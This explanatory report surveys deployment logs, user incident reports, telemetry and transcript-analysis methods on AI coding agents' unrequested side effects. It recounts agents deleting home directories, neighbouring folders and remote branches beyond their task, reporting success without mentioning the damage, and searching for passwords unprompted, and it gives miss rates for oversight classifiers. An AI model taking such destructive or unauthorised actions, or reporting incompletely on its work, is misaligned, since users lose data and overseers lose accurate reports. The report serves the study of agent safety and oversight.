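# What deployment logs and user incident reports show about AI agents' side effects

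## What counts as a side effect, and how it comes to be recorded

AI coding agents are programs in which a language model writes and runs code on a user's behalf. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor (a code editor with an agent built in) can read a project, edit its files, run shell commands and connect to outside services. They sometimes damage things that nobody asked them to touch. Evidence of such damage in everyday use comes from vendors' usage counts, session transcripts, logs that developers publish, and users' written accounts of what went wrong.

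Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent finds that old data files are causing the failure, so it writes and runs a script to delete them. The script's path points one folder too high, so it also deletes a data folder next to the project. The test passes and the agent reports success. The developer discovers the deletion only days later, when a different program will not start.

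In *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, a forum user describes asking the agent to "resolve a build issue" and soon afterwards finding the project and everything in its parent folder gone. The user said this was the second time it had happened. The cause was still unknown when the first reply came. The cause is clearer in a case recorded by Willison (2025), where Claude Code ran a delete command that listed three project folders and then the user's whole home directory.

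Here, an agent is an AI system with tools that let it act. Its model chooses the next step, and the software around the model, called the harness, checks that step against policy and routes it to the right tool, according to teaching slides from UT Austin. Each action through a tool is a tool call, such as one shell command or one file edit. In the example, writing the script is one tool call and running it is another. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the agent's next stop, and a session is one continuous piece of work made of one or more turns. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. The user of a coding agent makes part of that decision by choosing a setting.

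A side effect is a harmful change that an agent makes without the user asking for it or an attacker causing it. People who label incidents for research (coders) disagree about nearly every part of this definition.

### Where the boundary runs

An agent can cause a side effect without failing at its task, or fail without causing one. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attached two hidden tests to each task, one for whether the agent had done the job and one for whether a particular harm had occurred. In one example, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can safely run more than once. The agent makes it safe to rerun by emptying the second file, which completes the task but destroys that file's contents. The agents tested completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without the harm. Those figures don't apply to ordinary work, because the benchmark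 kept only tasks on which an earlier agent had already caused the harm. But in ordinary work too, users who see a test pass are reassured and don't look further.

Plain mistakes are harder to classify. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes what it calls general mistakes, such as clicking Delete instead of Save, because more capable agents should stop making them. It requires evidence in the agent's written reasoning that the agent was working towards the harmful outcome. That criterion probably excludes the deletions of July 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 tried to redefine the variable that holds the home directory's location and deleted the real directory instead. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, called this an "honest mistake" in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) treats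 unintended harm during benign use as a safety problem, so its definition covers the case. It seems right to include it, since the user lost files whether or not the agent's reasoning showed that it was working towards that outcome.

Coders also use different thresholds for "harmful change". *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) counts unrequested test and draft files as misbehaviour and finds them in up to 79% of runs on system tasks, though most developers would not mind a stray test file. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if the prompt does not explicitly or implicitly authorise it and it either changes the system's state or reads from a listed sensitive location. An agent that searches configuration files for passwords without authorisation and changes nothing is overeager under this definition, but it has not caused a side effect until it uses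 what it found.

Coders also have to decide whether the user asked for the harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a borderline case from the company's internal incident log. A user said "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete. A coder who takes the words literally will say the agent carried out the request, while another will say the user probably meant the copies on their own machine. Users can be unsure too. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, someone who had lost a folder outside the project reviewed their own cleanup instructions and listed the sentences that might have caused the loss.

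Qu and colleagues found that stating the permitted scope removes much of the difficulty. In their paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt included an explicit consent statement, but the rate was 17.1% without one. Real users seldom write such statements, so both the agent and the person who later classifies its actions have to infer what was permitted.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output, and the agent follows them. Cases where an agent is misled by text that nobody planted are harder to classify. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that relied on an eight-day-old documentation file and tried to overwrite a working production environment. This resembles an injection, but there was no attacker, so any damage counts as a side effect. Someone classifying an incident from a log alone may not know who wrote the misleading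 text or why. Collections of cases sometimes mix attacks and side effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists a data-stealing injection attack alongside a case in which a user asked GitHub's Copilot to delete the files it had created and lost all the project code.

Qu and colleagues had 50 runs labelled again to check agreement and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two experts gave the same label for severity of damage in 71% of cases and for cause in 65%. Al Hasan and Biswas report much higher agreement, with kappas of 0.93 and 1.00, but on sets of only 30 and 39 issues and after their annotators had trained together on 100 issues. This is good evidence that people can learn one team's codebook, but much weaker evidence that a different team would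 have labelled the issues the same way.

### How users supervise an agent

Claude Code's controls are unusually well documented, and other agents have rough equivalents. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the harness shows the user a permission prompt before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. The developer with the failing test would see the command that launches the cleanup script and could refuse it, but they might not recognize the danger. In *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning*, a Cursor user asked for a release zip and lost a folder of live notes, because the packaging script began by wiping its default output folder. Nothing in the command that launched the script indicated that it would delete files.

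Rules cut down the number of prompts. An allow rule lets matching commands through, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command in every mode. An allow rule for `npm test` lets through a single command, but one for anything beginning with `python` lets through whatever a Python script can do, so a cleanup script written in Python would run without prompting the user.

Auto-approve means that actions run without the user approving each one, and its scope varies by setting. Claude Code's acceptEdits setting approves file edits and common file commands, including deletion, but only inside the working directory, so a direct command to delete a neighboring folder would still prompt the user. The bypassPermissions setting drops nearly all prompts and safety checks. Cursor's equivalent is Auto-Run, and according to a reply in *Critical incident*, the agent will run a destructive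 command without confirmation when it is on. Codex has a full-access mode. Sottiaux said the July deletions happened most often in that mode, with no sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach) and no automatic review.

Auto mode and auto-approve both remove most prompts, but only auto mode puts another check in their place. The user's rules still apply first, except for very broad allow rules, which the harness suspends. Most reads and most edits inside the project then go through. Nearly everything else goes to a second model, the classifier, which allows or blocks the action before it runs. In Anthropic's description, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's prose, so the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to judge what the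 script does. The default rules block irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, so the classifier should stop the cleanup script. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the prompts normally come back.

In Anthropic's tests of an early version, auto mode's classifier let through about nine of 52 real overeager actions (17%) and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Because the sample of overeager actions was small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly assessed whether the user had consented, which human coders also find difficult to judge. Anthropic concludes that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched all checks off but arguably worse for people who read every permission prompt carefully.

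From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode unless the user has set a different mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The mode alone is therefore weaker evidence than before of what the user wanted.

Under any of these settings, the user can also watch the agent work and interrupt it. This helps when an agent spends twenty minutes on the wrong approach, but does little against a deletion that finishes in a second.

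### From the event to the record

A harm goes through five stages to become a published record: it occurs, is noticed, is logged or reported, is classified, and is published. Cases drop out along the way, and underreporting is the gap between the harms that occur and those that are recorded. Noticing alone can take months. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who learned from a $2,400 bill that their agent had set up an oversized cloud database six months earlier.

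The stages do not always come in that order, and each kind of evidence enters at a different one. Telemetry, the counts and timings that a product records about its own use, enters at logging. Logging starts before anything has gone wrong, so a session is in the data even if nobody notices a harm. But a deletion is recorded as one tool call whether it removed a temporary file or a year's work, so telemetry on its own can show a lot about exposure to harm and very little about harm itself.

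AI companies that analyze transcripts also start with stored sessions, but they use a model to detect and classify side effects. The model can in principle detect damage the user never saw, if the transcript contains some trace of it. The companies then decide which totals to publish.

Shared session logs become public when a tool such as SpecStory saves the conversation inside the project folder and the developer puts the project on GitHub. Researchers collect and label the sessions later. Tang and colleagues count a breakdown only where the developer objects in the chat, so they don't count cases where the developer restores a file and carries on without comment.

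Incident reports enter at the reporting stage, and only if a user notices the loss, connects it with the agent and writes it up. Later retellings can change the account considerably. After the GPT-5.6 deletions, OpenAI investigated what Sottiaux called "a handful of reports". Techzine wrote about the loss of files and entire production databases. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, turned press coverage into an entry, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). In its AI-generated summary, the model deletes files "autonomously" and "without authorization". The entry combines a number of separate losses and makes an honest mistake about a variable sound more deliberate.

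This is one reason why counting entries does not measure how often harm occurs. The larger reason is that the number of sessions or actions in which the harm could have happened is missing. Al Hasan and Biswas started from 16,586 GitHub issues, cut them to 789 with the help of three language models, and confirmed 547 safety failures by hand. Dividing 547 by 16,586 gives 3.3%, which is a share of complaints rather than of sessions or actions. The same 547 failures could come from a million sessions or a billion, and an issue tracker does not record how many there were.

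A percentage can have the same problem if it has the wrong denominator. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its automated safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Calculating a rate for all sessions requires multiplying each percentage by the chance that a session gets flagged, then adding the harms in unflagged sessions. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates. Suppose, for illustration, that the system flags one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions. The flagged harms then come to 6.3 per 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 100,000 auto-mode sessions, which reverses the ranking.

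Even when every session is counted, the rate of side effects depends on whether it is measured per session or per tool call. A session of four hundred tool calls offers more chances to delete something than a session of four, so a setting that encourages longer sessions can have a higher rate per session but a lower rate per tool call than other settings.

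## Usage telemetry: how much freedom users give coding agents

A coding product can record how people supervise an agent without storing what they type. Its software already handles every event in a session, including user messages, tool calls, permission prompts, the user's decision to accept or refuse each prompt, and the agent stopping. By timing and counting these events, the product can measure the length of each turn, the number of tool calls in it, the share of prompts that users accept, and the share of turns that they interrupt. It can also record the permission mode each session started in and the allow rules the user has set up.

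The data vendors publish about their customers is mostly counts. None of these counts records harm, but they do show how much an agent does between check-ins and how often a person had a chance to stop it. Full logs can hold much more. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* reports that the tools that investigate the company's security alerts can look up the original request, the approval decisions and the tool results in its own Codex logs.

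### How long agents work before they stop

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic timed each turn in interactive Claude Code sessions, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It has declined somewhat since mid-January.

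Turns that long are rare for any one person. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, found about four turns in a typical session. At that rate, an average user would get such a turn once every 250 sessions. The study also found an average of about ten actions per user message. The average was above 100 in about 2% of sessions and above 500 in one session in 2,300.

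The number of actions an agent takes is probably a better measure of exposure to side effects than the number of minutes it runs, because a long turn can contain very little activity. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code telemetry that Jellyfish, an analytics vendor, combined with GitHub data. It reports a median duration of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes, but it describes these figures sometimes as session lengths and sometimes as turn lengths, and its formula for turn length can't return less than one minute. A small sample of the longest runs included one agent that had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build and test process, and another that was running a scheduled check every ten minutes and producing nothing.

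Turn length also depends on the size of the task, the speed of the model and the user's willingness to leave the agent alone, and measuring turn length alone can't separate these factors. Anthropic notes that its Fast Mode generates output 2.5 times faster than the regular version of the same model, so a user who switches it on will get shorter turns while giving the agent the same freedom. Zed's *Agent Metrics*, a public page of turn times from a code editor that runs several companies' agents, attributes differences to the model's configuration, the complexity of the task and the infrastructure.

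Codex users were sending larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request sent to OpenAI's Codex. The share of sampled individual users who sent at least one request estimated to need more than eight hours of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. If Claude Code users were also sending larger tasks, their longest turns would have grown even if their trust in the agent had not changed.

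In Anthropic's expertise study, agents took about twelve actions per message for users whom a model rated as experts in the task, 140% more than the five they took for novices. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert added about 9%, which compounds to roughly 40%. Much of the raw gap therefore seems to come from what experts were working on and which models they used.

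Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain the longer turns, because the 99.9th percentile rose smoothly, and new releases should have produced jumps. This is suggestive, but people switch to a new model over days or weeks, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which would soften a jump. Jellyfish did see the 99.9th percentile jump above 150 minutes during early adoption of Claude Opus 4.7. It then settled near 90 minutes, within the previous model's range of 70 to 100, so the jump may have come from enthusiasts trying out the new release.

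The longest turns became shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the user base doubled between January and mid-February, bringing in new users, and partly because people went back to work after a holiday spent on hobby projects. If changes like these can affect the longest turns without any change in trust, the increase in the autumn may not mean that users came to trust the agent more.

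Jellyfish tried to measure supervision directly, as the share of a turn's time in which a person is active. By that measure, 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. Part of the gap arises because longer turns look less supervised even when the user does the same amount. A minute of typing takes up half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute one.

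### What users approve

Permission settings are a more direct record of what a user has allowed. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the default at the time as asking for approval before every file write and shell command, so part of the rise may come from people learning that they could turn the prompts off.

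The 40% figure also describes very heavy users. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so a user would have had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study came out. It is unclear from the curve whether these users became more permissive or whether more cautious users had stopped using the product by then.

Figures Anthropic published in August 2026 show that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions, the setting that drops nearly all checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

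A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are inattentive. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent at OpenAI that examines every request put to it and decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 went to this reviewer and it approved 713, or 99%. In tests on synthetic overeager actions, it refused about 90%. A reviewer can evidently approve a larger share of requests than Claude Code's users do and still refuse most of the actions it should refuse.

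The 3% refusal rate doesn't measure danger either, since people also refuse harmless commands when they would rather do the job another way. The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that many users read them, but it isn't evidence that users skip reading the prompts. Users are likely to have opinions about the choices in a plan, and rejecting it is a normal way to get a revised one.

An experiment described in the same Anthropic post gives better evidence of careless clicking. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a study environment with none of their own projects at risk, so people working on their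 own code might do better, but they would have to do several times better for their review to be reliable. Both readings of the 97% are probably right: most requests are safe, and most people aren't checking carefully for the ones that aren't.

Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in an earlier post on the design of auto mode. If the two figures are comparable, the refusal rate had fallen by more than half by August. But Anthropic does not say how it measured either figure, and the mix of prompts was changing as users added allow rules and moved to auto mode.

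Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands by hand. It adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter such as Python or Node, which amounts to nearly the same thing. The wording leaves it unclear whether those are percentages of all active users or only of the users who wrote a rule. If they cover all active users, about 48% had a very broad rule, which is almost everyone who wrote one. If they cover only the users who wrote a rule, about 24% of active users had a very broad one. Even the lower figure means that many people counted as approving actions manually had exempted the commands most able to do damage from approval.

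Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command that begins with `python`. One configuration file permanently approved a command that starts another Codex run with its checks switched off. These users worked at an AI company, so they presumably understood what they were allowing better than most users would.

### When users interrupt and agents stop

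In Anthropic's February data, users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to "some form of active monitoring," in which users step in when something goes wrong.

That may be right, but harder tasks would also produce more interruptions, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote. So would longer turns, since a user can only interrupt an agent that is still running. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That figure doesn't distinguish users who watched closely and saw nothing to correct from users who weren't watching.

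Experienced users may not step in more often overall, because refusing a prompt is also an intervention. The earlier approval figure implies that users refuse 7% of prompts. If each manually approved turn contained two prompts, about 14% of those turns would include a refusal. Moving another 20% of sessions to full auto-approve would then remove refusals from about 3% of all turns, less than the four-percentage-point rise in interruptions. With five prompts per turn, it would remove refusals from about 6% of all turns, more than the rise in interruptions. Anthropic hasn't published the number of prompts per turn, so total interventions could have risen or fallen.

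Anthropic used Claude to group the reasons why work stopped in 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. This goes beyond telemetry because it relies on the content of the transcripts. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Other users had received enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

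Preventing damage isn't a separate category. Interruptions of that kind may well be included in the 32%, since "stop, that's the wrong folder" would count as a correction, as would "use the newer library". Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from these figures how often an interruption prevented a side effect or came too late. The second category also affects how to interpret turn length, because the agent will have been stuck during some of the longest turns.

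Claude Code paused on its own most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for credentials or access (12%) and getting confirmation before acting (11%). It asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic considers these pauses an important kind of oversight but warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

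An agent pauses to ask when it has detected some uncertainty, so pauses can help prevent side effects from ambiguous requests, such as the instruction to clean up old branches. They will do much less about plain mistakes. The agent whose script pointed one folder too high had no reason to ask, because it had not detected that the path was wrong.

### Could users safely grant more?

Anthropic concludes from its February findings that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It supports this with the smooth growth of the longest turns and with data on its own employees. Claude Code's success rate on the employees' most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

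Anthropic also mentions an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Comparing this with the median turn of 45 seconds may overstate how much of the agent's capacity goes unused. Anthropic says the two numbers aren't directly comparable because METR's figure is the time a person would need, while turn length is the time the agent takes, which might be far less than five hours for the same task. Anthropic also points out that METR tests in an idealized setting where nobody interrupts and mistakes have no consequences.

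Median turn length is weak evidence of unused capacity, because some tasks are short. Renaming a function is a 45-second task however capable the model is. Showing an overhang would require identifying tasks that users supervised closely although the agent could have finished them alone, and turn length doesn't identify those. The employee data come closer, but a better model would produce more successes and fewer interventions even if users hadn't been holding the agent back before.

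The larger problem is the word "handle", because a 50% success rate means that half of the attempts fail, and a successful attempt can still do harm, as many did in the VERIHARM-BENCH tests. The evidence suggests that agents could plausibly work for longer on some tasks and still finish them. But neither turn length nor the METR estimate measures harm, so we can't tell from them whether longer work would cause more side effects. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. If so, a careful user may want to give an agent less autonomy than its capability would allow.

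### What other companies publish

No other source covers approvals and interruptions among ordinary customers as Anthropic's does. OpenAI has published a great deal about how much people use Codex. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for 2.5 hours, while those at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day. The total can exceed 24 hours because Johnston and colleagues add up the time of agents running simultaneously. About two-thirds of users outside the company never ran two turns at once during the week studied, while nearly 29% of those within OpenAI ran five or more at some point.

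A person running five agents can't watch all of them closely, so this count has some bearing on supervision, but the paper's main results don't include approval or interruption rates. They do show that only 60.3% of Codex turns called an external tool. Many turns therefore gave the agent little chance to damage anything, and including them in the denominator would lower the harm rate.

Cursor reports that the most engaged tenth of its users account for nearly two-thirds of all tokens, the units of text a model processes. Among its most engaged group, 86.6% had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. These figures measure volume and parallel work but don't show which commands users approved.

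*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions that began with nearly identical queries to Perplexity's Search product and to Computer, the company's agent. Computer worked for 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. Because the queries were so similar, task size can't explain much of that gap, as it could in Anthropic's data. But the study compares two different products and doesn't show how closely anyone supervised either of them.

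The code editor Zed publishes turn times for agents from different companies, which the companies themselves don't do. The data come only from users who opted in. Zed says it is unusual for an editor to have such data and publish it.

Approval rates wouldn't be comparable across companies even if every company published one. A low number of prompts can mean that the user trusts the agent, that a strong sandbox confines it, or that there is no protection at all. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex confines an agent to a sandbox by default and has a separate policy for when the agent must ask for approval. In the OpenAI snapshot, 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Claude Code's old default would have required approval for many of those. Cursor offers three settings, according to a reply in *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not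 all*: ask every time, run commands automatically in a sandbox, or run everything.

The Next Web notes that every statistic in the Codex paper comes from OpenAI, which has a financial interest in promoting the product. Anthropic is in the same position. Its August figures appeared in an announcement that argued for replacing manual approval, and a high rate of thoughtless approval supports that argument. This is no reason to think the numbers are wrong, but the companies choose which numbers to release, and outsiders can't recalculate them.

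### After the defaults changed

Most of the Claude Code figures describe a product that has since changed. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview in March 2026, opened it to all users in July, and made it the default in August. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to switch them over too. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

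New users who keep the default settings used to get frequent prompts and now get very few. The 97% approval rate can apply only to people who still get prompts, and the old auto-approve curve is of little use for understanding users who start in auto mode. The share of sessions that bypass all checks may have fallen now that users have a less drastic way to avoid prompts, but Anthropic hasn't published a figure from after the change. If it does, the change could serve as a natural experiment, since it reached many users on a known date for reasons unrelated to their own choices.

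Auto mode also provides a new measure, the number of actions its classifier blocks. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, which may be right, but wrongful blocks alone could produce a rate this high. In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. If that rate still held and the errors were independent, about 15% of sessions with forty tool calls would include a block even if the agent never tried anything dangerous.

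## Automated reading of transcripts by AI companies

A count of blocked actions doesn't show whether any of them would have done damage. To find out, someone has to read the transcripts, but AI companies hold millions of them, far more than their employees could read, and many contain private code or business information. Several companies therefore use privacy-preserving analysis, in which a language model reads the transcripts and gives analysts only totals and general descriptions.

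### How Clio turns transcripts into groups

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built for this purpose. The company developed it on conversations from its chat product, Claude.ai, but the same steps would work on an agent's sessions.

Clio starts by sampling conversations in one of two ways. One method picks model outputs at random and keeps only the latest one from each conversation, which gives long conversations more weight. The other picks conversations directly and weights them equally. The choice would matter in a study of side effects, which are more likely in long sessions. Analysts can also narrow the sample by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation. After Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer desktop in October 2024, the team ran Clio on conversations in which the model was operating one,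 to look for problems nobody had predicted.

The next step is to extract attributes, or "facets", from each conversation. Ordinary code can compute some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, a small model answers a question about the conversation in at most two sentences, under instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. For the developer with the failing test, the answer to "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" would be something like "to fix a failing test". It wouldn't mention the deleted data folder, because the user never requested a deletion. To find that, an analyst would have to ask a different question, such as whether the agent removed anything the user hadn't asked it to.

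Clio then groups similar conversations. An embedding model converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, and summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm sorts these lists into a fixed number of groups. It puts each summary in the group whose average is closest, recalculates the averages, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Two sessions about failing tests should end up in the same group even if the users worded their requests differently.

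Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts. For each remaining group, a larger model reads 50 summaries from the group and 50 from just outside it, then writes a short name and a two-sentence description that fits the first set and distinguishes it from the second. Another model scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means that a reader could identify an individual, and Clio removes the groups that fail. Analysts see the rest in a hierarchy, from broad headings to narrow ones.

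Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. Agent sessions with hundreds of tool calls are far longer and would cost more to read, but a large AI company could probably still afford a big sample.

### How accurate the readings are

The team checked each step by hand. Reviewers compared 200 summaries with the original conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Half of the conversations were random and Anthropic's safety tools had flagged the other half. The summaries were slightly more accurate for the flagged half (98% against 93%). The most common failure was leaving out some of the user's requests when a long conversation covered several topics. This suggests that summaries could miss side effects in agent sessions, which are often long and where the only trace of a side effect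 may be one command among hundreds.

Reviewers checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and found that about 3% of the conversations didn't clearly belong. The team also tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages whose topics it already knew. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of synthetic chats about harmful subjects, it got 84% right. The team attributes part of the drop to overlapping topics and part to lower-quality test data, because the model that wrote the chats tended to avoid harmful material.

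These tests measure whether Clio can determine what a conversation was about. Detecting a side effect is harder, because the reader has to work out what the user wanted, what the agent did and whether the difference caused harm. In a closer test, a model rated how concerning each of the 200 conversations was, from 1 to 5, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with those of human reviewers. The model can therefore rank conversations by concern roughly as the reviewers did, but the correlation doesn't show how often it would raise a false alarm if it had to answer yes or no.

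An automated auditor judged that about 10% of raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) later showed on a local copy of Clio that private details could still leak through all of its layers and that automated auditing missed major leaks.

### Variants with a formal guarantee

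Clio's privacy protections rest on tests of this kind, and a model that follows its instructions less reliably could weaken them. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, present a system from Google that replaces most of Clio's steps with ones that have a mathematical guarantee, known as differential privacy. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one has an extra conversation. A procedure M is differentially private if, for any set of possible outputs E,

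Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here ε and δ are small numbers that set how strong the guarantee is. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, adding or removing one person's conversation could change the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 1.1, so someone reading the output would learn almost nothing about whether that conversation was in the data.

Urania achieves this by adding random noise when it calculates the centers of the groups, counts the conversations in each group, and counts keywords. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, which in some versions has about 200 entries. A model then writes the group's description from the most common keywords alone, without access to any conversation. The ε values of the three noisy steps add up to the ε of the whole system.

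This guarantee limits what the descriptions can show about side effects. Because a single conversation can barely affect the output, a folder deleted in one conversation can't appear in it. Even a repeated type of accident would appear in a description only if the keyword list had a word for it and enough conversations in the same group shared that word. *Urania*'s evaluators preferred its descriptions to non-private ones, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), but a description can be clear and useful while leaving out every unusual event.

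Counts remain much more useful under a strict privacy guarantee. *How are viral trends different*, which applies Urania to image generation, also has a model answer multiple-choice questions about each conversation and releases the totals with noise added. The same could work for agents. For example, a model could answer whether the agent had destroyed something without permission. With an ε of 1 for that count, the noise would usually change the total by no more than three sessions, which would hardly matter among thousands of cases. A company could therefore publish a rate of side effects under such a guarantee, even though it couldn't describe the strangest ones.

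In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. The *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists them as a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab and METR. Anthropic commissioned an extra privacy audit for the pilot, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. If the program grows, outsiders could study side effects themselves instead of waiting for a company to do so.

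### What nearly a million tool calls showed

Anthropic's February 2026 study, which also measured turn length in Claude Code, includes the largest published analysis of agents' actions by this method. For this analysis, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Claude read each call together with the instructions and conversation that led up to it, then scored the call's risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

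A risk score of 1 means nothing bad would follow if the action went wrong, while a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. The score therefore measures potential rather than actual harm. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it appears to be operating independently. Anthropic gave Claude no rigid criteria for each level and treats the scores as a way to compare actions.

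Most calls scored low on risk. The riskier groups included moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory (4.8), retrieving patients' medical records (4.4) and deploying bug fixes to live web applications (3.6). Some highly autonomous work was fairly harmless, such as sending meeting reminders (autonomy 7.6, risk 1.7). Few groups scored high on both autonomy and risk.

Overall, 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, appeared irreversible.

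The figure for human involvement is probably too high. Anthropic checked Claude's labels and found that "no human involved" was nearly always correct, but "human involved" was sometimes wrong. This can happen when a transcript contains text from a person who isn't directing the agent, such as a customer whose message the agent is moderating. If one in ten of the "human involved" labels were wrong, for example, the true figure would be about 66%.

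Strictly, this makes 73% an upper limit on the human involvement that Claude could detect from the transcript. Some of Anthropic's customers may have people review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't observe, which would raise the figure. But a person can also be "in the loop" without having looked at a particular action, or can look at it and still approve something dangerous, as the testers did with most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

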